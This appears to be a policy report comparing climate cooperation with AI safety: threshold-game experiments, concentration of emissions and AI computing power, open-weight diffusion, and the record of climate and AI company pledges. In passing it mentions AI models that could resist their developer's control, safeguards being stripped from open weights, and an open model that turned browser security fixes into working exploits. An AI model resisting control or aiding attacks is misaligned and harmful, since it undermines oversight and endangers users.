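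The last result makes sense, because with a 10 per cent risk a player who gave nothing would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 after paying a fair share. But half the groups also failed when the risk was 90 per cent, even though failure was then clearly worse for everyone.

In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students communicated by proposing a total for the group and pledging an amount of their own, but neither was binding. The experimenters did not mention climate change.

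If the 150 chips are split evenly, each player buys 15, which costs €6. A player who backs out while the others buy their share saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss. The threshold thus turns the usual dilemma into a coordination game, and eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Since only the group's total mattered, the other nine could easily have covered the gap, but they had already made their choices.

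### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The same experiment included three versions with uncertainty. In one, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20. In another, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, which a computerised wheel picked after everyone had bought their chips. The third combined the two. Each version had ten groups, and the table gives average group totals.

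| What the players did not know | Chips proposed | Chips pledged | Chips bought | Groups with any chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 3 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce contributions, but uncertainty about the threshold halved them. Only four groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and that chance was at most 20 per cent. Players who did not know the threshold also pledged more chips and bought fewer than those who did. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while 82 per cent of those who knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 bought fewer than they had pledged.

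Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. It also pays each player 5 cents. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. An expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the group of ten, but its buyer gets only 20 cents of that, so no selfish player would buy one.

By the same calculation, each chip reduces the risk by more when the range of uncertainty is narrower. In this game, an expensive chip is no longer worth buying once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips, the €15 loss divided by the chip's net price of 95 cents. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, each centred on 150.

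| Threshold | Value of a critical €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the next row every group was certain to lose, although the range was only ten chips wider. The figures for the top and bottom rows exactly match those from 2012, so they presumably come from the same sessions and do not count as a replication.

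*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) provides a more independent check. In the study, 240 people at the University of Western Australia played a version of Milinski's ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The rest knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and that missing it would cost them 90 per cent of their remaining money. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

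Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average and had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that did not know it and received no warning contributed $101 and had a 42 per cent chance. Warning them that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 barely helped. Warning them that it lay between $108 and $132 raised contributions to $124 and the chance of success to 61 per cent, though with only ten groups in each treatment, the improvement in success could be luck. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower range contributed the $132, or $22 per member, that would have guaranteed their safety.

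Uncertainty reduced contributions in both experiments, by about 15 per cent in Australia and by half in Germany. The design of the games probably explains some of the difference, because in the Australian game even the first dollar reduced the risk. Results may be worse than in either game under conditions closer to the real situation, where the odds are also unknown. When experimenters have withheld the odds as well as the threshold, groups have done worse than when they knew the odds.

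### Do tipping points make climate more like AI?

Thresholds also give people a reason to object to contrasting climate with AI. If an ice sheet or an ocean current can tip suddenly, most tonnes of carbon may do little damage and one may be disastrous. Climate change then seems less like steadily accumulating damage and more like the single catastrophe that people fear from AI.

The objection is right about incentives, as the players' contributions of chips show. A known tipping point could deter free riding better than gradual warming does, while an unknown one could leave it as tempting as before. But a tipping point does not make the burden harder to divide, because crossing it does not depend on whose emissions caused the warming. Likewise, in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, only the total number of chips determined whether a group was safe.

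In an earlier experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, players in groups of six started the free-choice rounds with unequal funds. For the first three rounds, the software had forced three players to contribute the maximum, which left them poor, and the other three to contribute nothing, which left them rich. In groups that could not communicate, the rich went on giving much less than the poor. When players could announce what they intended to give, the rich signalled that they would make up for what the poor could no longer afford, and many more groups avoided the loss. This is burden-sharing by ability to pay, and it can work only because a rich player's dollar replaces a poor player's.

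AI may have a threshold too, such as a level of capability beyond which developers lose control of their models. One developer could cross it alone, whatever the combined capability of the world's models, so every developer has to stay below it. Caution would then resemble a weakest-link good with a threshold.

Students in Vienna played both kinds of threshold game in groups of ten, with non-binding pledges. When they knew the threshold, nine of ten groups succeeded under the weakest-link rule and six of ten under the sum rule. When they didn't know it, the average chance of success fell to 15 per cent under the weakest-link rule but only to 50 per cent under the sum rule. Average contributions hardly changed in either game. The weakest-link groups failed because a few people gave little or nothing and nobody else could make up for them.

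The Vienna results also show that people can cooperate on a sum even when the threshold is uncertain. The students there mostly kept their pledges, while those in Magdeburg did not, possibly because the Magdeburg students had first played practice rounds in which they could learn how unreliable pledges were.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold games directly to AI. Developers disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how the others would respond to a warning, so Mengesha expects them to invest too little in safety, much as the players did. He proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and governments would file plans for what they would do if particular dangers appeared. This is a sensible use of the finding that communication helps, at least for actors who want to cooperate but doubt that the others will.

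Mengesha goes too far, though, in saying that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. In the 2012 experiment, all ten groups that were unsure only of the consequences succeeded. On that evidence, tests that reveal which capabilities are dangerous might do more for cooperation than better estimates of how bad a disaster would be. But the players' possible losses ranged only from €10 to €20, and all were worth avoiding, whereas people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to avoid.

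### Pledges and peer review

Non-binding promises helped in several of these games, but the Paris Agreement adds a review in which countries examine each other's pledges and progress. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such a review makes people contribute more.

The 195 students played in groups of five. Each had 5 chips worth 10 cents and 15 chips worth €1. As before, every chip contributed paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to suffer a disaster that cost each member €20. Beyond 50 chips the risk fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100. The players first set a group target by taking the median of their proposals, then made individual pledges, then contributed in two stages.

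In three of the four treatments, the students also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grading took place after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the very end. Players knew about it in advance. Everyone could see each player's average grade, but the grades did not affect earnings.

Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. When grading came after the pledges or between the two stages, contributions were not reliably higher than without review. Grading at the end had the best result. Contributions were 19 per cent higher, and the average risk of disaster was 62 per cent instead of 84 per cent. But with ten groups in each of the two treatments, the difference in contributions fell just short of statistical significance. Any effect seems to have been indirect. Players who expected a review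 proposed higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and people who pledged more, or expected more of the others, tended to give more.

The grades suggest that the students took the exercise seriously. Those who graded at the midpoint ignored pledges and judged each other on what they had already given. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades. Students also graded themselves higher than their peers did.

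Groups that did well differed from those that did badly mostly in having fewer free riders. Of the eleven groups that contributed at least 75 chips, enough for an even chance or better of avoiding disaster, only one had a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged between one and two such players. These players reduced the total by more than their own missing chips, because people who had been willing to cooperate saw the low contributions and gave less in the second stage. Every group that contributed a lot had made high pledges, but so had some that contributed little.

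This suggests that a bad example can make even a summation good behave a little like a weakest-link good. The other players could have made up for the free rider's missing contribution, but many chose not to. A review that exposes free riders may therefore discourage the rest from contributing unless it also gives somebody a way to respond.

Pledges worked better in a laboratory game where players proposed their own contributions and the proposals took effect only if everyone accepted them. This rule increased cooperation in every setting the experimenters tried, apparently because players could offer to cooperate without risking being the only one to do so. The Paris Agreement has no such condition. A group of AI developers could adopt one, for instance by making an agreement to delay a kind of training run take effect only once all of them had signed.

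### From students to states and companies

Experiments like these are good at isolating causes. Groups facing a threshold between 145 and 155 often succeeded, while groups facing one between 140 and 160 never did. Both had the same money and the same kind of students, so the extra uncertainty is by far the most likely explanation. The success rates themselves are a much weaker guide to how governments would behave, since they varied a good deal even between Magdeburg, Vienna and Western Australia.

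Group size gives some reason for optimism about AI. A handful of frontier developers is closer in size to the pairs that rose to 7 than to the large groups that fell to 1. With five developers, one that is 95 per cent sure of each rival can be about 81 per cent sure of all four. But the pairs could recover from a bad round for about a dollar, while a developer that wrongly trusts a rival may not be able to recover at all.

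The small stakes are another problem. Players risked losing €15, and it is hard to know how people would act if they risked losing their country or their company. Fear of a real catastrophe might make them more careful, but a larger reward for breaking a promise might have the opposite effect. Barrett and Dannenberg found that players' attitudes to risk had no discernible influence on what they did, but that finding may not hold for much larger sums.

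Probably the most important difference is that nobody in the threshold games gained by getting ahead of the others. The games therefore fit countries that all want to avoid the same disaster better than they fit rivals in a race. The players also saw exactly how many identical chips everyone had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg note that even for climate, countries have expressed their pledges in different terms that are hard to compare. Safety work inside an AI company is even harder for outsiders to count.

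Most of these differences made the students' task easier than the real one, which is a reason to take their failures more seriously than their successes. But governments have tools that the students usually lacked. In a 2019 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg let groups vote on whether to make free trade conditional on contributing to a public good. Groups tried this link less often when it needed a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for the rest than when a single vote could impose it, but it was more likely to get everyone to contribute, and the players ended up better off overall.

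## How concentrated emissions and frontier AI are

In most of the threshold games, every player started with the same number of chips, but countries are far less equal in what they emit and in the AI they build. Critics of treating AI like climate change often say that a few actors create most of the danger from AI, while nearly everyone contributes to warming. Whether the figures support this depends a good deal on what one counts.

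### Who emits the carbon

The world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide this year, 32 per cent of it in China, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of the same research by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, puts the United States at 13 per cent and India at 8. These three countries therefore produce more than half of the total.

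The remaining emissions are spread across many countries. According to the Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026), Russia, Japan, Iran and Indonesia each produced between 2 and 5 per cent of the 2024 total, which brings the seven largest emitters to 64 per cent. International aviation and shipping, which belong to no single country, produced 3 per cent. Every other country produced less than 2 per cent, so reaching 80 per cent takes at least eight more countries, or 15 in all.

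*'We're only 1% of emissions'*, a newspaper survey by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, found 27 countries where national papers had carried the argument that the country could go slower because it emits only about 1 per cent of the total. Together these 27 emit just over 21 per cent. Adding the seven largest emitters brings the share to 85 per cent, and dropping the six smallest still leaves 80. The number of countries needed for 80 per cent is therefore between 15 and 28.

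If every small emitter were as large as the average of those 27, reaching 95 per cent of emissions would take the seven largest emitters plus 40 small ones (47 countries). The real number is probably higher, because the remaining 160 or so countries together produce less than 12 per cent.

These shares cover carbon dioxide from coal, oil, gas and cement, and assign it to the country that burns the fuel, even if the goods produced are exported. They exclude emissions from land-use change such as deforestation. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) describes these as harder to estimate, and including them brings the year's total to 43.3 billion tonnes. Emissions are spread slightly more widely across countries when methane and other greenhouse gases are counted. China, the United States and India together emitted 48.9 per cent of that broader total in 2025, according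 to figures from the EU's emissions database in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), so a fourth country is needed to pass half.

### Who has the computing power

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon, because researchers can count it and add it up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, expresses it as a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. It divides a chip's top speed at a standard kind of arithmetic by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s. The unit measures what the chips could do at full speed, not what anyone does with them.

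AI is much more concentrated by location than emissions are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. No other country has as much as China, so it takes at least four countries to reach 95 per cent. The American lead is also growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

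AI computing power is a little less concentrated when counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so it takes three or four companies to pass half. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. That figure leaves out chips rented abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. Adding the smuggled chips would not change it much, since Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about 3 per cent of the world total.

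But owning chips is different from building frontier models with them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates of the leading developers' share of AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably used between 10 and 15 per cent, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' work, image generators and Instagram's recommendation systems.

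| What one counts | Actors needed for 50% | For 80% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil carbon dioxide, by country | 3 | 15 to 28 | Probably more than 47 |
| AI computing power, by country | 1 | 2 | At least 4 |
| AI computing power, by owner | 3 or 4 | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| AI computing power, by developer using it | Probably more than 5 | More than 5 | More than 5 |

As the bottom row shows, it takes more companies to account for half of AI computing power, measured by use, than countries to account for half of carbon dioxide emissions. This counts against the view that a handful of companies control AI, though computing power may become more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years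 and reaches about 80 per cent within five.

### Who builds the leading models

Most of that computing power does not go into frontier models, so its distribution is weak evidence of who could build a dangerous one. A chart Poleg drew from Epoch AI's database of notable models shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

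One reason frontier AI is concentrated is the size of its facilities. Only three of the more than 60 giant AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

AI capability is even more concentrated. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. National percentages of capability mean little, though, because adding two models' scores together doesn't produce a more capable model.

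Computing power and capability are only proxies for danger. In late 2025 xAI used only about 4 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power, yet it was among the frontier developers. A careless company with a modest number of chips might create more risk than a careful one with many, and two models with the same capability score might differ greatly in how readily they help a criminal or resist their developer's control. Both measures are probably more useful for identifying who could cause a catastrophe than for estimating how likely each developer is to cause one.

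These data also can't show whether a catastrophe would come as a single event. The shares would be the same whether the danger was one runaway model doing irreversible harm or millions of small failures adding up, so people who believe in the single event need other evidence for it.

### What the small contributors add

Emissions are concentrated too, which is a fair point in defense of the climate comparison. China, the United States and India could do more for the climate than the next hundred countries combined, yet governments still ask every country to contribute. If burden-sharing works when three countries produce half the emissions, it is not obvious why it should fail when one or two countries have most of the AI.

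Countries that each emit less than 2 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide together produce 33 per cent of it, slightly more than China. At this year's level of emissions, their share is about 12.5 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes before it reaches 1.5 °C of warming. If the seven largest emitters stopped burning fossil fuels now, the small ones alone would emit that much in about 12 years. The newspapers in ECIU's survey are right that their own countries hardly matter individually, but the 27 countries together emit as much as the United States and India combined.

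On the same test, countries without a frontier developer add almost nothing to the risk that frontier developers create, as in the earlier probability model. This holds even though AI is used nearly everywhere. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in almost 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure.

The computing data don't necessarily contradict this, because a country can host chips without controlling the models they run. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18 per cent of the chips. If risk were proportional to computing power, that would be a substantial tail, more than half the size of the climate one. But a data centre in Norway or Malaysia may belong to an American company and be used to answer questions with a model built in California. If the host country switched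 it off, the developer would lose some customers but still have the model. Those chips would matter more if someone used them to train a frontier model, or to run one that its developer could no longer control.

Some countries without a frontier developer can still influence frontier AI through the chip supply. Almost all the computing power behind leading models depends on chips from one manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan could slow frontier AI around the world by restricting exports, though this would also do Taiwan great harm. A country with no such factory could not slow it even slightly in this way.

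### How quickly others catch up

So far, this section has treated the number of frontier developers as fixed. Building the most capable model gets more expensive every year, but matching last year's best gets cheaper, so a capability that only a few companies have today may be widely available before long.

Better chips account for part of this. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million in five years, even if nobody discovered a better method. Better methods also lower costs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance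 within a year or less.

Open-weight releases like R1 spread a capability especially fast. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model on their own machines, train it further and try to remove its safeguards. The strongest open-weight models in recent comparisons are Chinese, and American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have also released weights. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not cover every source, though, because Mistral in France has released weights too.

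Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI compares the difference in score to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill, and in October 2026 it was six to seven months for cyberattack and defence. Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the models have.

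How concentrated frontier AI looks also depends on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares an open model with the first closed model that scored at least as well. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model available by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. When the leading models are improving fast, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

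The newest evidence on whether Chinese models have caught up with the US frontier is mixed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish. By November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Chinese developers face export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a better model's answers.

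Even a free model is harder for some people to run than for others. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 needs the memory of 35 H100s. Companies, governments and well-funded criminals can probably get that hardware, while most individuals would have to rent it or wait for a smaller model.

### From a few leaders to many weak links

Suppose five developers each have a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Four keep their models private and the fifth publishes its weights. Anyone can now get that help, despite the other four developers' restraint. The most capable model that any developer releases determines what the public can download, so keeping a capability out of circulation is a weakest-link good.

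Once a model's weights are available outside the developer, the people who hold them could also become weak links. In a made-up example, each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year.

| People with the capability | Chance that at least one causes a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 86% |
| 40,000 | 98% |

With 1,000 holders, the risks are small enough that the total is close to their sum, so a defender of burden-sharing could still talk about each country's share of it. With 40,000, this no longer holds. If governments stopped half of the holders, the chance of disaster would fall only from 98 to 86 per cent. Stopping another quarter would bring it to 63 per cent, and most of the benefit would come from stopping the last 10,000. A country's effort would therefore achieve little unless nearly all the others acted too.

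Policing would also be hard to divide between countries. Someone who wants to misuse a model can download it in one country, run it on rented chips in a second and attack a third. A government that catches twice its share of criminals does not make up for a neighbour that catches none, because the criminals can move there.

There is already some evidence of these dangers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit the delay between publishing a security fix for the Firefox browser and delivering it to users. The model turned published fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. These attacks are far from a global catastrophe, and the same model could presumably help defenders find flaws. But anyone with a modest budget could now develop attacks that used to require a specialist.

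Diffusion therefore strengthens the case for including every country in AI safety, since someone in any of them might have a dangerous model. But each country would owe the same minimum level of protection, like the families on the island, rather than a share of a total.

The timing of a mistake also matters. A country that emits too much this year can cut more next year, but a developer cannot recall a model it regrets publishing, because the copies on other people's computers go on working.

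## What climate pledges and AI pledges have delivered

Since developers can't recall a model they have published, a lot depends on what they promise beforehand and whether they keep those promises. AI companies have made joint safety promises only since 2023, while governments have made climate promises for more than thirty years, so the climate record is the better place to start.

### Kyoto's missing countries

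The United States, the largest emitter among the countries with Kyoto targets, signed the treaty but never ratified it. In *After Paris*, a comparison of climate and AI summits, Perlo (2025) writes that much of the American opposition arose because the treaty set no target for China. American politicians did not want to limit their own industry while Chinese factories could burn coal without limit. Canada ratified the treaty but withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target.

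Perlo's statement that many countries missed their targets by the 2012 deadline is a little harsh, because Kyoto let a country that emitted too much buy spare allowances from others and counted this as compliance. Most of the spare allowances belonged to Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries, whose emissions had collapsed along with their heavy industry in the 1990s. A government could therefore keep its promise by paying for cuts that would have happened anyway.

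Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to a UN Environment Programme summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Most of the growth came from countries without targets, so even perfect compliance with those targets would have made only a modest difference.

### Ten years of Paris pledges

The Paris Agreement got nearly every country to join, at least at first, by letting countries choose their own targets. In 2015, before the agreement, scientists said the world could warm by as much as 5 °C, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. But that was the top of a range, so comparing it with today's central estimates overstates the agreement's effect.

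UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report estimates warming by 2100 both if governments continue their current policies and if they also carry out their pledges in full.

| Year of report | Current policies | Pledges fully carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6 to 2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3 to 2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

The first two rows are from UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the third is from Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Changes in UNEP's methods accounted for 0.1 °C of the improvement in 2025, so not all of it was real progress. The estimate for pledges then rose in 2026, probably in part because the United States had left the agreement in January. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the effect of removing the American targets at 0.06 to 0.07 °C.

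The gap between projected warming under current policies and under pledges is small. It is 0.2 °C in UNEP's latest estimates and only 0.1 °C in Climate Action Tracker's, which project 2.7 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. The small gap is weak evidence that governments are keeping their word, because many of them promised little. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) observes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver. Many other countries need stronger policies to meet theirs.

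Climate Action Tracker's warming estimate falls to 2.1 °C if governments also meet their binding long-term targets, but most of today's leaders will have left office long before anyone can check whether those targets were met.

UNEP also compares the newest pledges with the cuts that the Paris goals require. It now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.5 °C without temporarily exceeding that level by more than 0.1 °C, so the last row shows the smallest overshoot still possible.

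| Cut in emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, fully carried out | 5 to 8% | 11 to 15% |
| Path to stay below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5 °C | 18% | 45% |

Even if every government kept its climate pledges, the world would make only about half of the emissions cuts needed by 2035 to stay below 2 °C, and about a third or less of those needed for the lowest overshoot.

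Governments have also been late to submit their climate targets for 2035. These were due in February 2025, but only 60 parties, under a third, had submitted one by the end of September, according to UN News (2025). About two thirds of countries now have. The late governments faced no penalty, and neither did the United States when it left the Paris Agreement.

### Pledges or cheaper solar panels?

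Emissions have grown by only 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, less than half the earlier rate. It is unclear how much of this slowdown is due to the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reported that UNEP gave the agreement a "pivotal" role in lowering the warming estimates, but over the same decade, solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. A solar farm lowers the estimates by the same amount whether a utility builds it because it is cheaper than a coal plant or to help its government keep a pledge.

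The two causes are also hard to separate because climate policy helped make the technology cheap. Germany subsidised solar power years before Paris, and the resulting demand helped manufacturers grow and cut costs. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But these policies can work without an international pledge, and governments have other reasons to adopt them, such as cleaner air or less dependence on imported fuel.

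Rogelj's observation is relevant because a target weaker than a country's emissions trend can't be what is bringing its emissions down. In countries that are falling short of their targets, the pledge may still be pushing governments to do more, though not enough. Climate Action Tracker also finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years, despite a new round of pledges in that time. This suggests that Paris has helped, but accounts for much less than the full fall in projected warming since 2015. Nobody can say how much it contributed without knowing what governments would have done with the same cheap solar panels and no agreement.

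### Three rounds of AI promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The White House set up no way to monitor whether they did.

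Companies made a second round of AI pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

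This is the closest thing in AI to a Paris-style pledge, because each company writes its own target and reports on it publicly. It is also a promise of restraint, unlike most of the White House commitments. But each company both sets its threshold and decides whether its model has reached it. The text encourages companies to consult governments and outside evaluators but gives neither a veto.

Few Chinese developers signed in Seoul. That December, however, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar commitments sponsored by a state-linked think tank. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found close similarities on testing and transparency. The main difference was that the Chinese text did not focus on red lines that companies must not cross.

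Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, though early press reports gave slightly different numbers. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build in ways to shut the models down, even during training and internal use. All signatories agreed to publish safety test results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings.

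The Paris Call goes further on verification than the earlier commitments, since it calls for oversight by national authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. But it includes no penalties, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the home governments of nearly all the frontier developers are missing. This gap is worse than Kyoto's, because when the United States stayed out of Kyoto, the other countries could still cut their own emissions.

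### How well companies have kept their word

The most thorough check of the White House commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which employees can reach its model weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

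The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple the lowest, with four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Scores for protecting model weights were especially low. Eleven companies got nothing, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower one.)

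The researchers counted a lack of disclosure as failure, so a company with excellent security that chose not to describe it would have scored zero. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, including some that got them because they made no models that produce either.

Even an accurate score would not show what the commitments changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies have good reason to do that anyway because it helps sell the product. AI pledges therefore have a version of the solar panel problem, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain what they did differently because of a commitment.

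The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. In September 2024, only four companies had published one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). When the Paris summit opened in February 2025, Wildeford listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

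Sixty per cent is a poor result for a pledge that only required companies to write and publish a document. Still, the rush just before the deadline strongly suggests that the pledge caused several companies to act. This is better causal evidence than anyone has for Paris's effect on emissions, although it concerns what companies wrote rather than how safe their models were.

The frameworks are weaker than their number suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. These Seoul results cannot be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' results for the White House commitments, because they looked for evidence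 that companies had kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues judged how good the promises were.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most did not commit to major decisions such as pausing development, and used phrases like "may consider" instead. An outside reviewer would find it hard to say whether a company had broken such a promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to turn each commitment into specific procedures that a reviewer can look for.

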